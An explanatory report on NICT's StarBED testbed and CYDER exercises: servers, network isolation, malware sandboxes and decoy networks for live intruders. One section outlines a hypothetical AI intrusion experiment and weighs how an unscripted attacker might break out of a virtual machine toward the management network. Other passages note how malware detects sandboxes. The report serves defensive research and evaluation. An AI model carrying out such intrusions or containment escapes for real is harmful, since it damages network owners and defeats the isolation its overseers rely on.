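# Japan's StarBED testbed and CYDER cyber defence exercises

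## What NICT, StarBED and CYDER are

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) is Japan's public research institute for communications technology. It runs StarBED, a cluster of physical servers in the city of Nomi, Ishikawa prefecture, where researchers rebuild computer networks and experiment on them. It also runs CYDER, a course in which staff of government bodies, local authorities and critical infrastructure operators practise what to do after an attacker has got into their organisation's network. The two became linked because CYDER's organisers wanted trainees to work inside a copy of a large organisation's network, and StarBED had the servers to build one on.

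### A research agency that also trains

NICT is a national research and development agency, Japan's legal form for public bodies whose main work is research. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sets its objectives for several years at a time, and NICT writes its own plan to meet them. According to the ministry's *第６期中長期目標（案）と第５期中長期目標との比較表*, which compares a draft of the latest objectives with the previous ones, NICT is the country's only public research institute specialising in information and communications technology. Its remit is work that universities and companies cannot sustain over long periods, including research on transmitting information and using radio waves, supporting other people's research, and broadcasting standard time.

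Article 14 of the NICT Act lists the institute's work. Item 1 covers research and development. Item 7, which parliament added in 2016, covers cybersecurity exercises and other training, which NICT conducts to spread the results of its work under item 1. Both items appear in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構法の一部を改正する等の法律新旧対照条文*, a table that sets a later amendment beside the older text. The amendment kept the exercises and added the task of advising owners of poorly protected communications equipment. As part of that task, NICT may log in to other people's devices through their weak passwords, but only under a plan that the minister has approved. An experiment in which AI systems attack an emulated network would be research rather than training, so it would probably fall under item 1 and not under the narrow permission to log in to devices, which has a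 different purpose.

CYDER and StarBED belong to different parts of NICT. The National Cyber Training Center runs CYDER. NICT formed the centre on 1 April 2017 from an earlier research centre for security training, according to *ナショナルサイバートレーニングセンター*, a chapter of NICT's annual report. One of the centre's two units organises the courses, and the other researches training. By 2024 the centre was part of NICT's Cybersecurity Research Institute, alongside two laboratories, a centre that watches for insecure devices and an office for cooperation with industry and universities. In 2019, StarBED belonged to a centre for communications testbeds.

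### StarBED: real software on an imitated network

The Telecommunications Advancement Organization of Japan opened a laboratory in Ishikawa on 20 April 2002 and started StarBED there with 512 servers, according to NICT's *History of StarBED Project*. NICT was formed two years later, when that organisation merged with the Communications Research Laboratory. The number of servers has since risen past a thousand and fallen again; NICT's more recent *Our Center* puts it in the hundreds.

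The founders built StarBED because research groups that wanted to test Internet technology at scale had each been putting together their own facilities. According to NICT's *What's StarBED5*, a permanent shared facility would let equipment, tools and know-how pass from one project to the next, making research cheaper and quicker. Engineers call a shared facility for running experiments on real or imitated equipment a testbed. For example, a university group might borrow forty servers for a week to try out a new routing method, then return them for another project to use.

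The borrowed servers on StarBED run real operating systems and programs in real time over an imitated network, which is called emulation. NICT's *StarBED3とは*, a guide to the facility's third phase, distinguishes this from simulation, in which a computer only calculates how a system would behave. In an emulation, the machines actually communicate, and the experimenter observes what they do.

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. A modeller might assume that the number *I* of infected computers in an office of *N* grows at the rate β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*), where β is how quickly one infected computer infects others. Computing the whole curve takes a moment. Emulating the same outbreak requires *N* computers or virtual machines (software copies of computers), and it takes as long as the real outbreak would. But the emulation can reveal events that the formula leaves out,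 such as a mail server crashing under the load and cutting off the worm's route.

StarBED's builders chose emulation because the Internet is hard to model. In *Realistic Simulation of Internet*, Miyachi, Nakata and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the great number of machines that run independently on very different hardware and software. They addressed it with a testbed of ordinary PCs and switches. StarBED is strictly an emulation testbed, but as the paper's title suggests, people in the field have used "simulation" and "emulation" loosely, and NICT itself has called StarBED an "Internet simulator".

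Users can combine the two methods, though. NICT (2019) described set-ups in which PCs imitate sensors, a simulator supplies the physical conditions around them, and users plug in their own equipment. In such a set-up, an emulated heating controller could read temperatures that a simulator calculates. Since the fifth phase of the project began in April 2021, NICT has been working to connect simulated, emulated and real parts in a single experiment and to let the experimenter change each part's level of detail.

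### CYDER: practice for the people who run office networks

CYDER stands for CYber Defense Exercise with Recurrence. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications started it in fiscal 2013 (April 2013 to March 2014) as a five-year programme. According to the ministry's *CYDER（実践的サイバー防御演習）の概要*, an outline from the third year, it was meant for administrators of internal networks at government offices and large companies. They came in teams and practised the whole of incident handling: finding the infected machines, stopping the damage from spreading, working out the cause and reporting to their superiors. The ministry used StarBED to reproduce the internal network of an organisation with several thousand staff, and claimed that no other exercise in Japan used an environment of that size.

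NICT at first supplied the servers for a programme that belonged to the ministry. In April 2016 parliament made the exercises part of NICT's own work, with effect from 31 May. *国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構法及び特定通信・放送開発事業実施円滑化法の一部を改正する等の法律の概要*, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' summary of the amending law, gives the official reasons. The ministry wanted the exercises to draw on NICT's technical knowledge and large facilities, and expected an operator with that knowledge to improve their quality and keep them running steadily. It also wanted to extend them to local authorities across the country. The law requires the minister to seek the opinion of the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, which coordinates the government's cyber policy, on the exercises when setting NICT's objectives.

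The same summary outlines CYDER at the time of the handover. In Nomi, 150 servers carried the imitation network, including its mail, web, file and database servers and staff PCs. The summary places the mock attackers in Shinagawa, Tokyo, and shows JGN-X, NICT's high-speed research network, as the link to Nomi. The attackers used real malware. For fiscal 2015, the organisers had modelled the scenario, the scripted course of the incident, on a targeted attack against the Japan Pension Service, which administers public pensions.

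A cyber range is an emulated network built for practising or testing attack and defence. StarBED as a whole is a testbed, because its users can run almost any network experiment on it. CYDER's staff built a range on some of its servers by setting up an imitation ministry to attack. A range does not have to run on a testbed. For Balikatan 2026, a military exercise in the Philippines, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command provided a deployable range, on which live attackers faced defenders from seven countries, including Japan.

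CYDER is civilian rather than military training, and it teaches the administrator's job. NICT offers it to national bodies, local authorities, infrastructure operators and other companies, and counted more than 8,200 trainees in fiscal 2025, including those who took only the introductory online course. In the 2026 classroom courses, according to a leaflet (NICT, 2026), teams of up to four people investigate an incident on real machines, deal with outside contractors, discuss how to keep the organisation working and write a report for stakeholders. CYDER does not include striking back at attackers. NICT held contests between attackers and defenders in a separate course, Cyber Colosseo, for the civilian security staff of the Tokyo 2020 Olympic and Paralympic Games.

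Japan's military cyber exercises are separate from CYDER. The Ground Self-Defense Force holds a multinational exercise, Cyber KONGO, and Japan takes part in Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organises. In the 2026 round, Japanese participants in Tokyo formed a joint team with Lithuanians, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2026). The electronics company NEC (2026) reported that it had helped design and build the Japan team's exercise environment and had trained participants beforehand.

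The main dates are these:

- **April 2002:** StarBED opens.
- **Fiscal 2013:** the ministry starts CYDER.
- **May 2016:** the amended NICT Act takes effect, and NICT takes CYDER over.
- **April 2017:** NICT founds the National Cyber Training Center.
- **April 2018:** the centre puts CYDERANGE into regular use. Staff had until then made scenarios and exercise networks by hand; this software generates them automatically, as NICT announced in NICT's *サイバー演習自動化システム“CYDERANGE”の開発と実運用の開始*, a press release.
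- **April 2026:** NICT begins a new five-year plan under a new president, Hideo Ohno.

### What an AI intrusion experiment would ask of such a place

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and tools by itself over many steps. In an AI intrusion experiment, researchers test whether an agent can carry an attack through an emulated network from entry to goal. For example, they might build the network of an imaginary town hall, with twenty staff PCs, a mail server and a database of residents behind an internal firewall. They would give the agent control of one clerk's PC and tell it to copy a marked record from the database. They would then log every command and note whether the agent finds the database server, obtains an administrator's password, passes the firewall and reaches the record.

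The town hall network could be mistaken for one from CYDER, but an AI agent's attack isn't scripted. CYDER's staff write the scenario, so they know beforehand which machines the attacker will touch and what traces the trainees should find there, but not how the trainees will respond. An AI agent may try any machine it can reach, including ones that a scriptwriter would have included only as background, so each has to react as a real one would. The researchers also have to keep all of the experiment's traffic away from outside systems without being able to predict the attacker's next step.

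NICT is already interested in the capabilities that such experiments measure. Its Cybersecurity Research Institute now includes an AI Security Research Center, and NICT's July newsletter (NICT, 2026) described the centre's work on a platform for evaluating large language models, including the risk that attackers will misuse them. That account does not mention StarBED, so we have to judge from the testbed's own record whether it could host large AI intrusion experiments and what it would lack for them.

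The evidence on StarBED and CYDER is uneven. Design papers and manuals establish what StarBED's servers and control software could do when the documents were written, which for some parts was many years ago. Reports of experiments and contests are better evidence of what the testbed can do in practice because they describe networks that were actually built and run, though usually with people or scripts as the attackers. CYDER's records count trainees and sessions, which is weak evidence of skill. Measurements of the exercise-building software help show how quickly NICT could set up a network and how large it could be. Laws, plans and annual reports provide the evidence on who may use the facility and whether it will still be running in five years. Much of this material comes from NICT, its ministry or the people who built the systems, so it is more reliable on what exists than on how well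 it works.

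## StarBED's servers, networks and control software

Every physical server in StarBED, called a node by its engineers, connects to two networks. One carries the experiment's traffic. Users switch the node on and off, load its software and fetch its logs over the other, so they can rebuild the experiment's network without losing contact with the nodes.

### Two networks for every node

*StarBED and SpringOS Architectures and Their Performance* (Miyachi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2012) describes the wiring as of October 2010. Each node had one port connected to the management network, which staff rarely reconfigured, and one to four ports connected to the experiment network's switches. A server on the management network gave each node a fixed address, so users could reach the node even when the experiment's network was only partly set up.

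The main reason for the second network was to stop control traffic and experiment traffic from disturbing each other, as 宮地, 知念 and 篠田 explained in *StarBED* (2007). For example, if a researcher were timing how fast a worm spreads across 200 nodes while the nodes sent their logs to a file server, the logs would slow the worm on a shared network and distort the measurement.

The separation also leaves users free to choose addresses, so a team can give the experiment ports the same addresses that the imitated organisation uses. In *Realistic Simulation of Internet*, Miyachi and colleagues pointed out that without a fixed management network, someone would have to set each node's address at its console, which isn't feasible with many nodes. If the management network fails, staff can still operate all the consoles from one place.

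Isolation, which means keeping an experiment's traffic from reaching any outside system, relies on the same layout. In 2010 a firewall stood between the experiment networks, the management network, the network for users' everyday work and the Internet, and it usually kept experiments cut off from everything else. StarBED also has physical links to two research networks, WIDE and NICT's own JGN. Users who want such a link request it when they book, according to an older NICT user guide, *Regarding the Use of Hokuriku StarBED Technology Center Facilities*. NICT stopped offering JGN connections as a separate service in March 2026 but still uses the network to join StarBED to its other test facilities. Isolation therefore depends on how staff configure the switches and the firewall, and a mistake could open a path out.

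The management port is the weak point in an experiment with an unscripted attacker. An intruder with administrator rights on a physical node would have access to both of its network connections, one of which leads towards the servers that store disk images and control power and switches. The 2010 control software checked that a user owned a node or switch port before changing it. Miyachi and colleagues timed that software but reported no attempt to attack it. Researchers could lower the risk by confining the attacker to a virtual machine connected only to the experiment network, because the attacker would then have to break out of the virtual machine before reaching the management port.

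Several groups can use StarBED at once, each with its own nodes, which raises the question of whether one group's attacker could reach another group's machines. *Report of the Third Global Experimentation for Future Internet (GEFI 2018) Workshop* (Berman, Keahey and colleagues, 2019) records a discussion in Tokyo at which researchers asked how to guarantee that a private network is isolated from others on the same equipment. They were discussing software-controlled networks in general and did not identify a fault in StarBED. Anyone planning to run a capable attacker on shared equipment would still need to test the separation first.

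### One set of cables, many networks

Each experiment port has a permanent cable to a large switch, and users form networks with VLANs, or virtual local networks, so staff do not have to move cables between experiments. In 2010 the switches had about 2,100 ports for these cables. A user assigns a VLAN number to each switch port, and the switch passes traffic only between ports with the same number. Nodes in different VLANs therefore cannot reach each other directly, even if their cables plug into adjacent ports.

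In the imaginary town hall from the previous section, each machine gets its own node. The twenty staff PCs and the mail server are in VLAN 234, and the database server is in VLAN 235. Another node has a port in each VLAN and runs firewall software, so all traffic between the staff PCs and the database server has to pass through it. To see what an attacker could do without the firewall, the researcher moves the database server's port from VLAN 235 to VLAN 234. This change takes two lines in a configuration file and puts the PCs and both servers on a single flat network without any recabling.

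VLANs only determine which machines share a segment. Users turn nodes into routers or bring their own routers to carry traffic between segments. To imitate a slow or unreliable line, they run a program such as dummynet, which can delay packets, on a node.

Building a network this way takes minutes. In the 2010 tests, Miyachi and colleagues needed 146 seconds to put 128 ports into one VLAN and 390 seconds to create 128 VLANs with one port each, so an office network with a few large segments was quicker to set up than a network of many small ones. A VLAN that spanned two switches took about four minutes more. Setup time grew in proportion to the number of ports, and the researchers expected several thousand ports to take a long time.

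### From 512 small servers to about 250 large ones

StarBED's node count roughly doubled in its first seven years and has since fallen to about a quarter of that peak, but each node is now far more powerful.

| Year | Groups in service | Servers | Memory per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A–E | 512 | 0.5 GB |
| 2006 | A–F | 680 | 0.5–2 GB |
| 2010 | A–H | 1,070 | 0.5–8 GB |
| 2023 | W, X | about 250 | 512 GB |

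StarBED had 1,070 nodes in 2010. The Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, a nearby university, had bought 150 of them, in group G, for its own experiments and let others use them when they were free. In 2011 NICT retired groups A to E and installed groups I to L. *実験専用のPCクラスタによる実験環境*, a 2018 NICT flyer, still put the total at about 1,000 PCs. NICT then withdrew the remaining older groups, and only groups W and X have been in service since April 2023, according to NICT's *StarBED Equipment*. That page doesn't give the number of nodes in them, but an NICT brochure put the number of PCs available in fiscal 2023 at about 250.

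Both groups consist of Dell PowerEdge R650 servers. Each server has 512 GB of memory, four 25-gigabit network ports and two 480 GB solid-state disks. The equipment list appears to show two 28-core processors per server. The experiment switches connect the nodes through a backbone of up to 200 gigabits per second. An earlier version of NICT's *StarBED Equipment* gave the same figure, so the figure may be older than the servers.

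StarBED can now emulate more computers with fewer servers because one server can run many virtual machines, each of which needs its own share of memory. In 2010, its 1,070 nodes had about 4.5 terabytes of memory in total. If 250 nodes have 512 GB each, the total today is 128 terabytes, about 28 times as much. However, users can no longer give a thousand emulated computers a physical machine each. This matters for measuring performance, because virtual machines on one node compete for its processors and disks, but less for an intrusion, in which an attacker mostly deals with software.

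### An experiment with SpringOS, step by step

For most of StarBED's history, users ran experiments with SpringOS, a suite of programs that prepared the nodes and switches and then carried out the user's script. NICT has since withdrawn it, but the papers on SpringOS are still the clearest account of what happens during an experiment.

The user begins with a description file that defines each kind of node, the networks that join them and the commands each kind should run. Most experiments contain many similar machines, so the user can define one client and ask for sixteen of them.

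Reservation has two stages. First, the user books physical nodes and VLAN numbers with StarBED's staff. The old guide advised users to request a few more nodes than they needed, because nodes can crash. When the experiment starts, a program called the Experiment Resource Manager matches the machines in the description to the nodes the user has booked, and locks those nodes so that nobody else can take them. The builders separated the stages because SpringOS was optional. Users with their own management tools could stop after the first stage and use the bare nodes as they liked.

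To set up many nodes with the same software, the user first installs an operating system and programs on one node. The *pickup* command saves an image of that node's disk to a file server, and *wipeout* writes the image to all the other nodes. Each target node starts a small temporary system that runs without a disk, downloads the image over the management network and writes it to its disk. Each node can then use its management address to set node-specific details, such as its name.

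Miyachi and colleagues copied a Linux system on a 20 GB partition to 128 nodes of group H in about 26 minutes, or 12 seconds per node. Data left on the disk by deleted files compresses badly, so the team first overwrote the unused space with zeros. On a group H node, this shrank the compressed image from 2.4 GB to under 0.9 GB. Without compression, copying to 128 nodes took more than six hours. The single file server was the likely bottleneck, and the team planned to strengthen it.

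SpringOS then sets the VLANs and runs the script. A coordinating program called *kuroyuri* sends each node its list of commands, and a small helper program on the node executes them. If some nodes have to wait for others, the helpers send messages to the coordinator, which signals them when to continue. In one test, every node signalled that it was ready, waited for the address of a target machine, sent that machine five test packets and signalled that it had finished. This took only half a second longer with 150 nodes than with one.

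The helpers can also upload log files to the management servers at the end. The user analyses the logs, restores the switches and nodes to their initial state, and returns them.

SpringOS users could build a network automatically and then take over by hand. A fully scripted run suits a test of a routing protocol, but an intrusion experiment needs the script only for the set-up and must then leave the machines to the attacker. The ability to take over by hand is also important for exercises. 宮地 and colleagues, who built StarBED, claimed it as an advantage over Netbed, a rival American testbed. They said Netbed queued experiments and ran them as batches, so it suited neither teaching nor research in which one result guides the next step.

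The same authors admitted that experiments on real machines are hard to repeat exactly. A small difference in one node's starting state can grow into a large difference across the network. Scripts help by issuing each command at the same point in every run. A technical report by the WIDE Project, a Japanese Internet research group, described another tool, built on StarBED's resource manager, that saves the configuration of a whole experiment and restores it later, using other nodes of the same specification if the original ones are busy or broken. A researcher who wants to give an AI agent fifty attempts at the same network needs a way like this to reset it.

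### TENTOU, Smithsonian and CyReal

NICT has replaced most of the software from StarBED's first decade. The tools no longer in service include SpringOS, XENebula, QOMET and Xburner, according to NICT's *StarBED Features & Advantages*. XENebula ran very large numbers of virtual machines, QOMET emulated wireless networks, and Xburner generated background traffic. These three were already out of service when SpringOS was still the basic tool, according to *StarBED Features and Advantages*, the equivalent page for the project's previous phase.

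The loss of Xburner may matter for intrusion experiments, because defenders on real networks have to pick out the attacker's packets among thousands of ordinary ones. NICT's list of current tools contains no obvious successor, though the list is not exhaustive, so experimenters may have to supply the everyday traffic themselves.

TENTOU is now the general control software. It manages the testbed's machines together and lets users load existing programs as well as the ones they want to test. Users can also package their own programs for TENTOU to run. Smithsonian links simulations with emulations, and NETorium emulates large wireless networks. We can infer little from the 2010 timings about how fast TENTOU prepares an experiment, since both the software and the servers have changed.

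These tools reflect a change in what StarBED is used to test. In 2016 NICT began to extend it from core Internet technology to household and industrial devices. 宮地 argued in *StarBED4プロジェクト* that such devices need careful large-scale testing because a fault in a networked appliance can injure someone. These tests have to include the devices' physical surroundings, which simulators model.

CyReal is NICT's environment for combining such calculations with real software. Users build it on StarBED's nodes, with TENTOU as the control layer. They write a description of the experiment, and the control program installs operating systems and configures software on the PCs. A small agent program (not an AI agent) on a PC receives commands, keeps its clock in step with the others and passes on values from the simulators. The experiment's traffic travels separately and can flow as freely as on a real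 network. In slides from 2026, NICT listed evacuation, wireless links and communication between devices as things to model.

NICT described one example in its brochure. One simulator works out the routes of people or cars, and another calculates how strong the radio link would be at each point. PCs that imitate radio equipment apply those values to their traffic, and an ordinary web server answers requests over the resulting connection. The researcher can then measure how web pages load for someone driving through a town, without transmitting any radio waves.

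The same method could extend a cyber range beyond office computers. For example, an emulated town hall could be connected to a simulated waterworks, so that an intruder who changed a pump's settings from a clerk's PC would see the water level fall. NICT still offers both StarBED and CyReal in the planning period that began in April 2026, according to its *About the Testbed Research and Development Promotion Center*.

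### How many machines fit on a node

A modest virtual office PC might have 4 GB of memory. If memory were the only limit, one current node with 512 GB could hold 128 of these PCs, and 250 nodes could hold 32,000. In practice the number would be lower.

The node's own operating system and the software that runs the virtual machines take some of the memory. If they need 32 GB, 120 machines fit in the rest. Disk space is a tighter limit. The node's two 480 GB disks mirror each other, so it can store only 480 GB, or 3.75 GB for each of 128 machines. The Linux system that Miyachi and colleagues installed in 2010 filled about 3 GB, and a current Windows desktop needs many times that. At 40 GB each, only 12 complete copies would fit on a node. Engineers usually get around this by having all the virtual machines read one shared disk image and storing only each machine's changes, or by keeping the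 disks on a separate file server.

Processors and network ports also limit how many virtual machines a node can run. If a node has 56 cores, 128 virtual machines would have less than half a core each. That may be enough for PCs that are idle most of the time, but not if they all start a virus scan at once. Four 25-gigabit ports shared among 128 machines would give each less than 0.8 gigabits per second, which is ample for office work. The figure of 128 is therefore a maximum, and a realistic number depends mostly on how busy the machines are and how much of their disks they can share.

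### What a million machines would be

NICT has made much larger claims. When group H arrived in 2009, NICT said that StarBED could handle experiments "for hundreds to a million node level". The 2018 flyer gave a lower maximum of several hundred thousand with virtualisation. The 2026 slides describe StarBED as a base for emulation at the level of a million machines, but do not define "machine".

The nodes of 2010 had 4.5 terabytes of memory in total, so a million machines would have had about 4.5 MB each, far too little for an office PC of the time. The table repeats the calculation for 250 current nodes, ignoring the memory that the nodes themselves need.

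| Memory per machine | Machines per node | Machines on 250 nodes | Disk space per machine | What might run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 128 | 32,000 | 3.75 GB | an office PC with a shared disk image |
| 1 GB | 512 | 128,000 | 0.94 GB | a small Linux server |
| 128 MB | 4,096 | 1,024,000 | 0.12 GB | a very small Linux system or a single program |

So a million is arithmetically possible today, but only for machines that do very little.

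The 2009 claim most likely referred to sensors and other simple devices. *StarBED2*, by Nakata, Uda and colleagues, described a design for emulating hundreds of thousands of such devices at three levels, but reported no measurements. At the lowest level, StarBED would imitate a device's processor, instruction by instruction. At the middle level, it would imitate only the services that an operating system provides to programs. At the top level, the user would write just the application, and StarBED would supply everything underneath. Each higher level lets a PC emulate more devices but leaves out more of the software that a real device would have. A sensor emulated at the top level has no operating system of its own, so an attacker could not exploit operating system flaws in it.

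宮地 and colleagues chose virtual machines for StarBED because they run ordinary operating systems without changes, and programs behave as they would on a physical PC. They considered virtual machines unsuitable for measuring performance and testing device drivers. Nakata and colleagues planned to run dozens of virtual machines on each PC, but warned that the loss of realism would sometimes be unacceptable.

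A sensible compromise is to use the most realistic machines only where the experiment needs them. In an early study of group communication over the Internet, researchers built a network of more than 1,000 nodes on StarBED. They used physical PCs for the core of the network, whose behaviour they wanted to observe, and virtual machines for the users who only generated traffic. They also sent traffic to a university in Nara and back to include the delays of a real line. With an unscripted attacker, it is harder to decide which machines need to be realistic, so it is safer to make every reachable machine at least a full virtual machine, which limits the network to tens of thousands of machines at most.

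Many experiments have needed far fewer nodes than the headline figure. NICT's *Utilization Examples* lists an early study of online games that used about 300 nodes and a 2015 test of ultra-high-resolution video that used 16 nodes with 16 virtual nodes. These sizes are better evidence of ordinary use than the headline figure, though they do not prove that a large experiment would fail.

### A copied disk and a lived-in office

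The design papers show that the builders could install hundreds of machines, connect them in any arrangement and command them almost simultaneously. The installation times and synchronisation delays do not show how closely such a network resembles a working organisation. In *Realistic Simulation of Internet*, Miyachi and colleagues wrote that the best test would use an exact copy of the Internet, including what people do on it, and called this "next to impossible". 宮地 and colleagues added that no testbed can easily offer the full variety of hardware and software found outside it.

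An emulated office network has the same problem on a smaller scale. Copying one disk image to a hundred nodes produces a hundred identical PCs. In a real town hall, one clerk might have saved a password in a spreadsheet, another might have put off an update for two years, and a retired employee's account might still work. Intruders often move between machines through weaknesses like these, so an emulated network without them may be harder to break into than the original, or easier if every PC has the same flaw. To test how faithful an emulated office is, researchers would have to have comparable attackers target both it and the organisation's real network, and compare how far they got.

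## Security experiments and contests run on StarBED

In slides from 2005, Yoichi Shinoda, one of StarBED's builders, listed several security uses for the testbed. Researchers could emulate strictly isolated networks on the scale of the Internet to study how viruses spread and how floods of traffic knock out servers, and emergency response teams could train there. He also proposed a network-sized trap for real attackers, noting that "this one is not isolated", since outsiders need a way in. NICT and its partners later built versions of all three, although the trap seems to run on servers outside StarBED.

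### Malware in a sealed network

Analysts run malware on isolated machines so that it cannot infect anyone, but many malicious programs first check whether they can reach a well-known website or other server. If nothing answers, the program may stop or do something harmless. Some programs also look for signs that they are running in a virtual machine, because analysts often use virtual machines.

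Miwa, Miyachi and colleagues (2007), in *Design and Implementation of an Isolated Sandbox with Mimetic Internet*, considered two ways to satisfy the first check. They could let the malware's test connections reach the real Internet through a filter, or isolate the malware and answer it with false services. They chose the second because a filter that lets the checks through might also let an attack through.

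The team kept the false Internet small by imitating only what an infected PC can observe: whether a server answers, how many routers lie on the way and how fast the connection is. They built a small office network on StarBED with its own mail, web and name servers. Outside it they placed imitations of Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft's website and the time server that Windows XP contacts by default, and used software to add realistic delays. Most of these ran as virtual machines, but the malware ran on a physical node with an unpatched copy of Windows XP, so it had no virtual machine to detect. The team put the whole sandbox on separate VLANs and checked the separation with nmap, a program that probes a network for reachable machines.

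At the start of each test, the physical node ran Linux, which restored a clean Windows disk and placed a malware sample on it. The node then restarted in Windows and ran the sample for five minutes. A controller forced another restart through the node's power-management hardware, because an infected Windows might not respond to an ordinary command. Back in Linux, the node collected the logs and prepared the next sample. The team ran each of its 581 samples with and without the imitation Internet. Running them all in one sandbox would take about 97 hours for the five-minute runs alone, so the team designed the system to run many sandboxes in parallel on StarBED's identical nodes.

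The imitation Internet increased network traffic for 569 of the 581 samples. The number of samples that looked up a domain name rose from 107 to 351, and the number of names they looked up rose from 123 to 658.

However, more traffic does not prove that the malware failed to detect the imitation, since a program that gets an answer to one request often sends another. Miwa and colleagues acknowledged that they would have to analyse each sample in detail to be sure. Only 14 samples visited the false Google and seven the false Microsoft site, and none contacted Yahoo! or the time server. For 366 samples, the imitation did not change the number of packets sent over TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and many other kinds of data. These samples probably got little further than looking up names.

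Many of the names belonged to servers the team had not imitated, and the prototype could not add new ones for a particular sample. The team planned to fix this and also wanted to let samples fetch files and commands through real networks, which would have meant opening the sealed sandbox.

By 2008 another group, in the WIDE Project, had built a much larger imitation Internet. It emulated the routing between 10,000 of the independently run networks that make up the Internet, using virtual machines on 120 physical nodes. That was about a third of the 28,744 networks in the public dataset the group worked from. The emulation used private addresses and reproduced the routes between the networks, but not the offices and servers inside them. It would suit a study of how an attack disrupts routing better than a study of how an intruder searches an office network.

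### STARDUST: letting attackers in

NICT built STARDUST to lure human attackers into an imitation of an organisation's network and watch them. Tsuda (2018) called these imitations "parallel-world networks" and described them as close copies based on a real network's configuration. A sealed sandbox cannot show what the person behind the malware would do next, because that person cannot connect to the infected PC. Victims seldom publish their logs, so researchers have few other ways to see what intruders do once inside.

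STARDUST has close ties to StarBED but probably doesn't run on it. Tsuda, Tomine and colleagues (2017), in *STARDUST*, described imitation networks of virtual machines on VMware servers. They built the networks with Alfons, NICT software that also prepared exercises on StarBED, and Miyachi co-wrote the paper. Kanaya, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *STARDUST*, described the servers, storage and virtual networking of a new version that NICT brought into service in October 2023. Neither paper names StarBED as the host. STARDUST is therefore better evidence of NICT's experience with live attackers than of what StarBED can handle.

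To start a trial, an analyst runs malware on one of the imitation office PCs. The malware contacts its operator's server, and the operator can then control the PC remotely. The connection passes through what NICT calls a wormhole, a link that brings the traffic out through a real organisation's network, so the operator sees an address belonging to that organisation. The designers required the link to let the imitation machines reach the Internet but keep them from reaching the organisation's real computers. STARDUST copies all the traffic at the virtual switch, where the operator cannot see the copying. The current version also records each virtual screen every two seconds.

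Tsuda and colleagues reported four trials:

| Dates | Decoy documents and emails | What the intruder did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2015 | No | Looked around, then tried to format the disk and shut down the PC |
| 25 March–11 April 2016 | Yes | Ran 27 commands in about half an hour |
| 27–31 May 2016 | Yes | Ran 36 commands within 15 minutes and took a staff list |
| 18 August–30 September 2016 | Yes | Explored the network, tried to steal login credentials and installed more malware |

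The researchers suspected that the first intruder had recognised the PC as a decoy because it held no documents or emails. They concluded that an imitation office needs to look used, and filled the later ones with folders, emails and lists of recently opened files. Their conclusion is plausible, but the trials are weak evidence for it. The first trial involved malware from a different attack campaign, so the intruder's behaviour may have had nothing to do with the missing documents.

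The researchers observed the longest trial for 43 days, though the intruder was active for only part of that time. They nevertheless compared the 43 days with a maximum of about six hours in earlier research.

The intruders were evidently working by hand. One typed "whomai" instead of the command *whoami*. Another used wildcard characters to open folders with Japanese names, apparently to avoid typing Japanese, and looked up the file server's address before using it in the next command. The three later trials all involved one campaign, and the mix of commands was similar in each, so the researchers inferred that its members were following a manual. NICT (2018) tentatively suggested that such attackers are not very advanced. Ordinary office staff rarely use these commands, so an organisation could set an alarm to go off when someone does.

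*Executing RATs in a Long-Term Observable Customized Online Sandbox* (Hiruta, Umemura and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent results, from a larger set of malware. The researchers ran 41 samples of remote-control malware that they had collected between May and October 2024. They switched off the PC's built-in virus protection and gave the malware administrator rights. Only 14 samples connected to their operators' servers, and the researchers saw further activity on the PC in 10 of those cases. The first activity appeared after one minute to 25 hours of observation, and the longest connection totalled nearly 294 hours over 35 days. Experiments with human attackers therefore require patience and many attempts, and researchers have little control over who attacks.

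Operators opened a decoy file named as a password list, stole passwords from browsers and downloaded more malware. Kanaya and colleagues reported that, in a separate trial, an intruder opened a chat window on the PC and asked which country it was in. Hiruta and colleagues listed 14 techniques they had seen, none of which involved moving from one machine to another. The default network has several segments so that analysts can watch such movement. These trials showed that the imitation PCs were convincing enough for intruders to steal from them, but hardly tested the rest of the network.

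### Keeping a shop open under attack

In the Hardening contests, each team runs an online shop while the organisers attack it for eight hours, and the teams compete for the highest sales. NICT has hosted the shops on StarBED for at least 21 rounds, the first on 21 April 2012 and the most recent on 8 October 2025. NICT's history of the testbed lists 18 of these rounds, omitting one from November 2014 and two from 2015.

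The rules require teams to balance security against business. In the 2015 contests, each team started with ten million yen of virtual money to spend on stock and, optionally, on security products and services. A program played the customers, who could buy only while the shop was working, so a team that took its shop offline to remove an intruder would lose sales until it was back up. The organisers also posed as the company's president and as clients complaining about faults, and prompt, sensible replies helped to bring customers back.

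The contests grew quickly in their first years:

| Contest | Machines per team | Machines in total | StarBED nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | 5 | 43 | 43 |
| October 2012 | 10 | 114 | 26 |
| June 2014 | 22 | 154 | 30 |
| June 2015 | 22 | 335 | 57 |
| November 2015 | 21 | 275 | 49 |

The first contest used only physical machines, and the later ones in the table used virtual machines. In June 2015, twelve teams shared 335 machines on 57 nodes, or about six machines per node. StarBED kept the machines running for a working day while people attacked and repaired them. The contest ranked teams by sales, which can reflect good management or luck as well as technical skill.

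StarBED has also hosted courses with real malware. In 2008, about 20 students took part in a three-day exercise there, which the WIDE Project described in its annual report. The designers planned for incidents such as worms, phishing and a hijacked PC inside the student's own network. Students had to detect the attack, contain it, recover and write a report. Each student needed a separate copy of the network so that worms could not spread to other students' machines, and staff had to clean the machines before the next exercise. Like Miwa and colleagues, the designers chose physical PCs.

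A later education project, enPiT-Pro Security, has used StarBED for practical sessions since 25 May 2019. NICT lists 13 dates up to 2 November 2025, usually one in spring or early summer and one in autumn, but only one in 2025. The list does not include the size or difficulty of the exercises.

### Realism and the danger of a leak

The sandbox, STARDUST and the contests each made a different trade-off between realistic attacks and the risk of their traffic escaping. A network can also be partly isolated, and *Design and Implementation of an Isolated Sandbox used to Analyze Malware*, by Miwa, Kadobayashi and Shinoda, defines degrees of isolation and describes how malware evades it.

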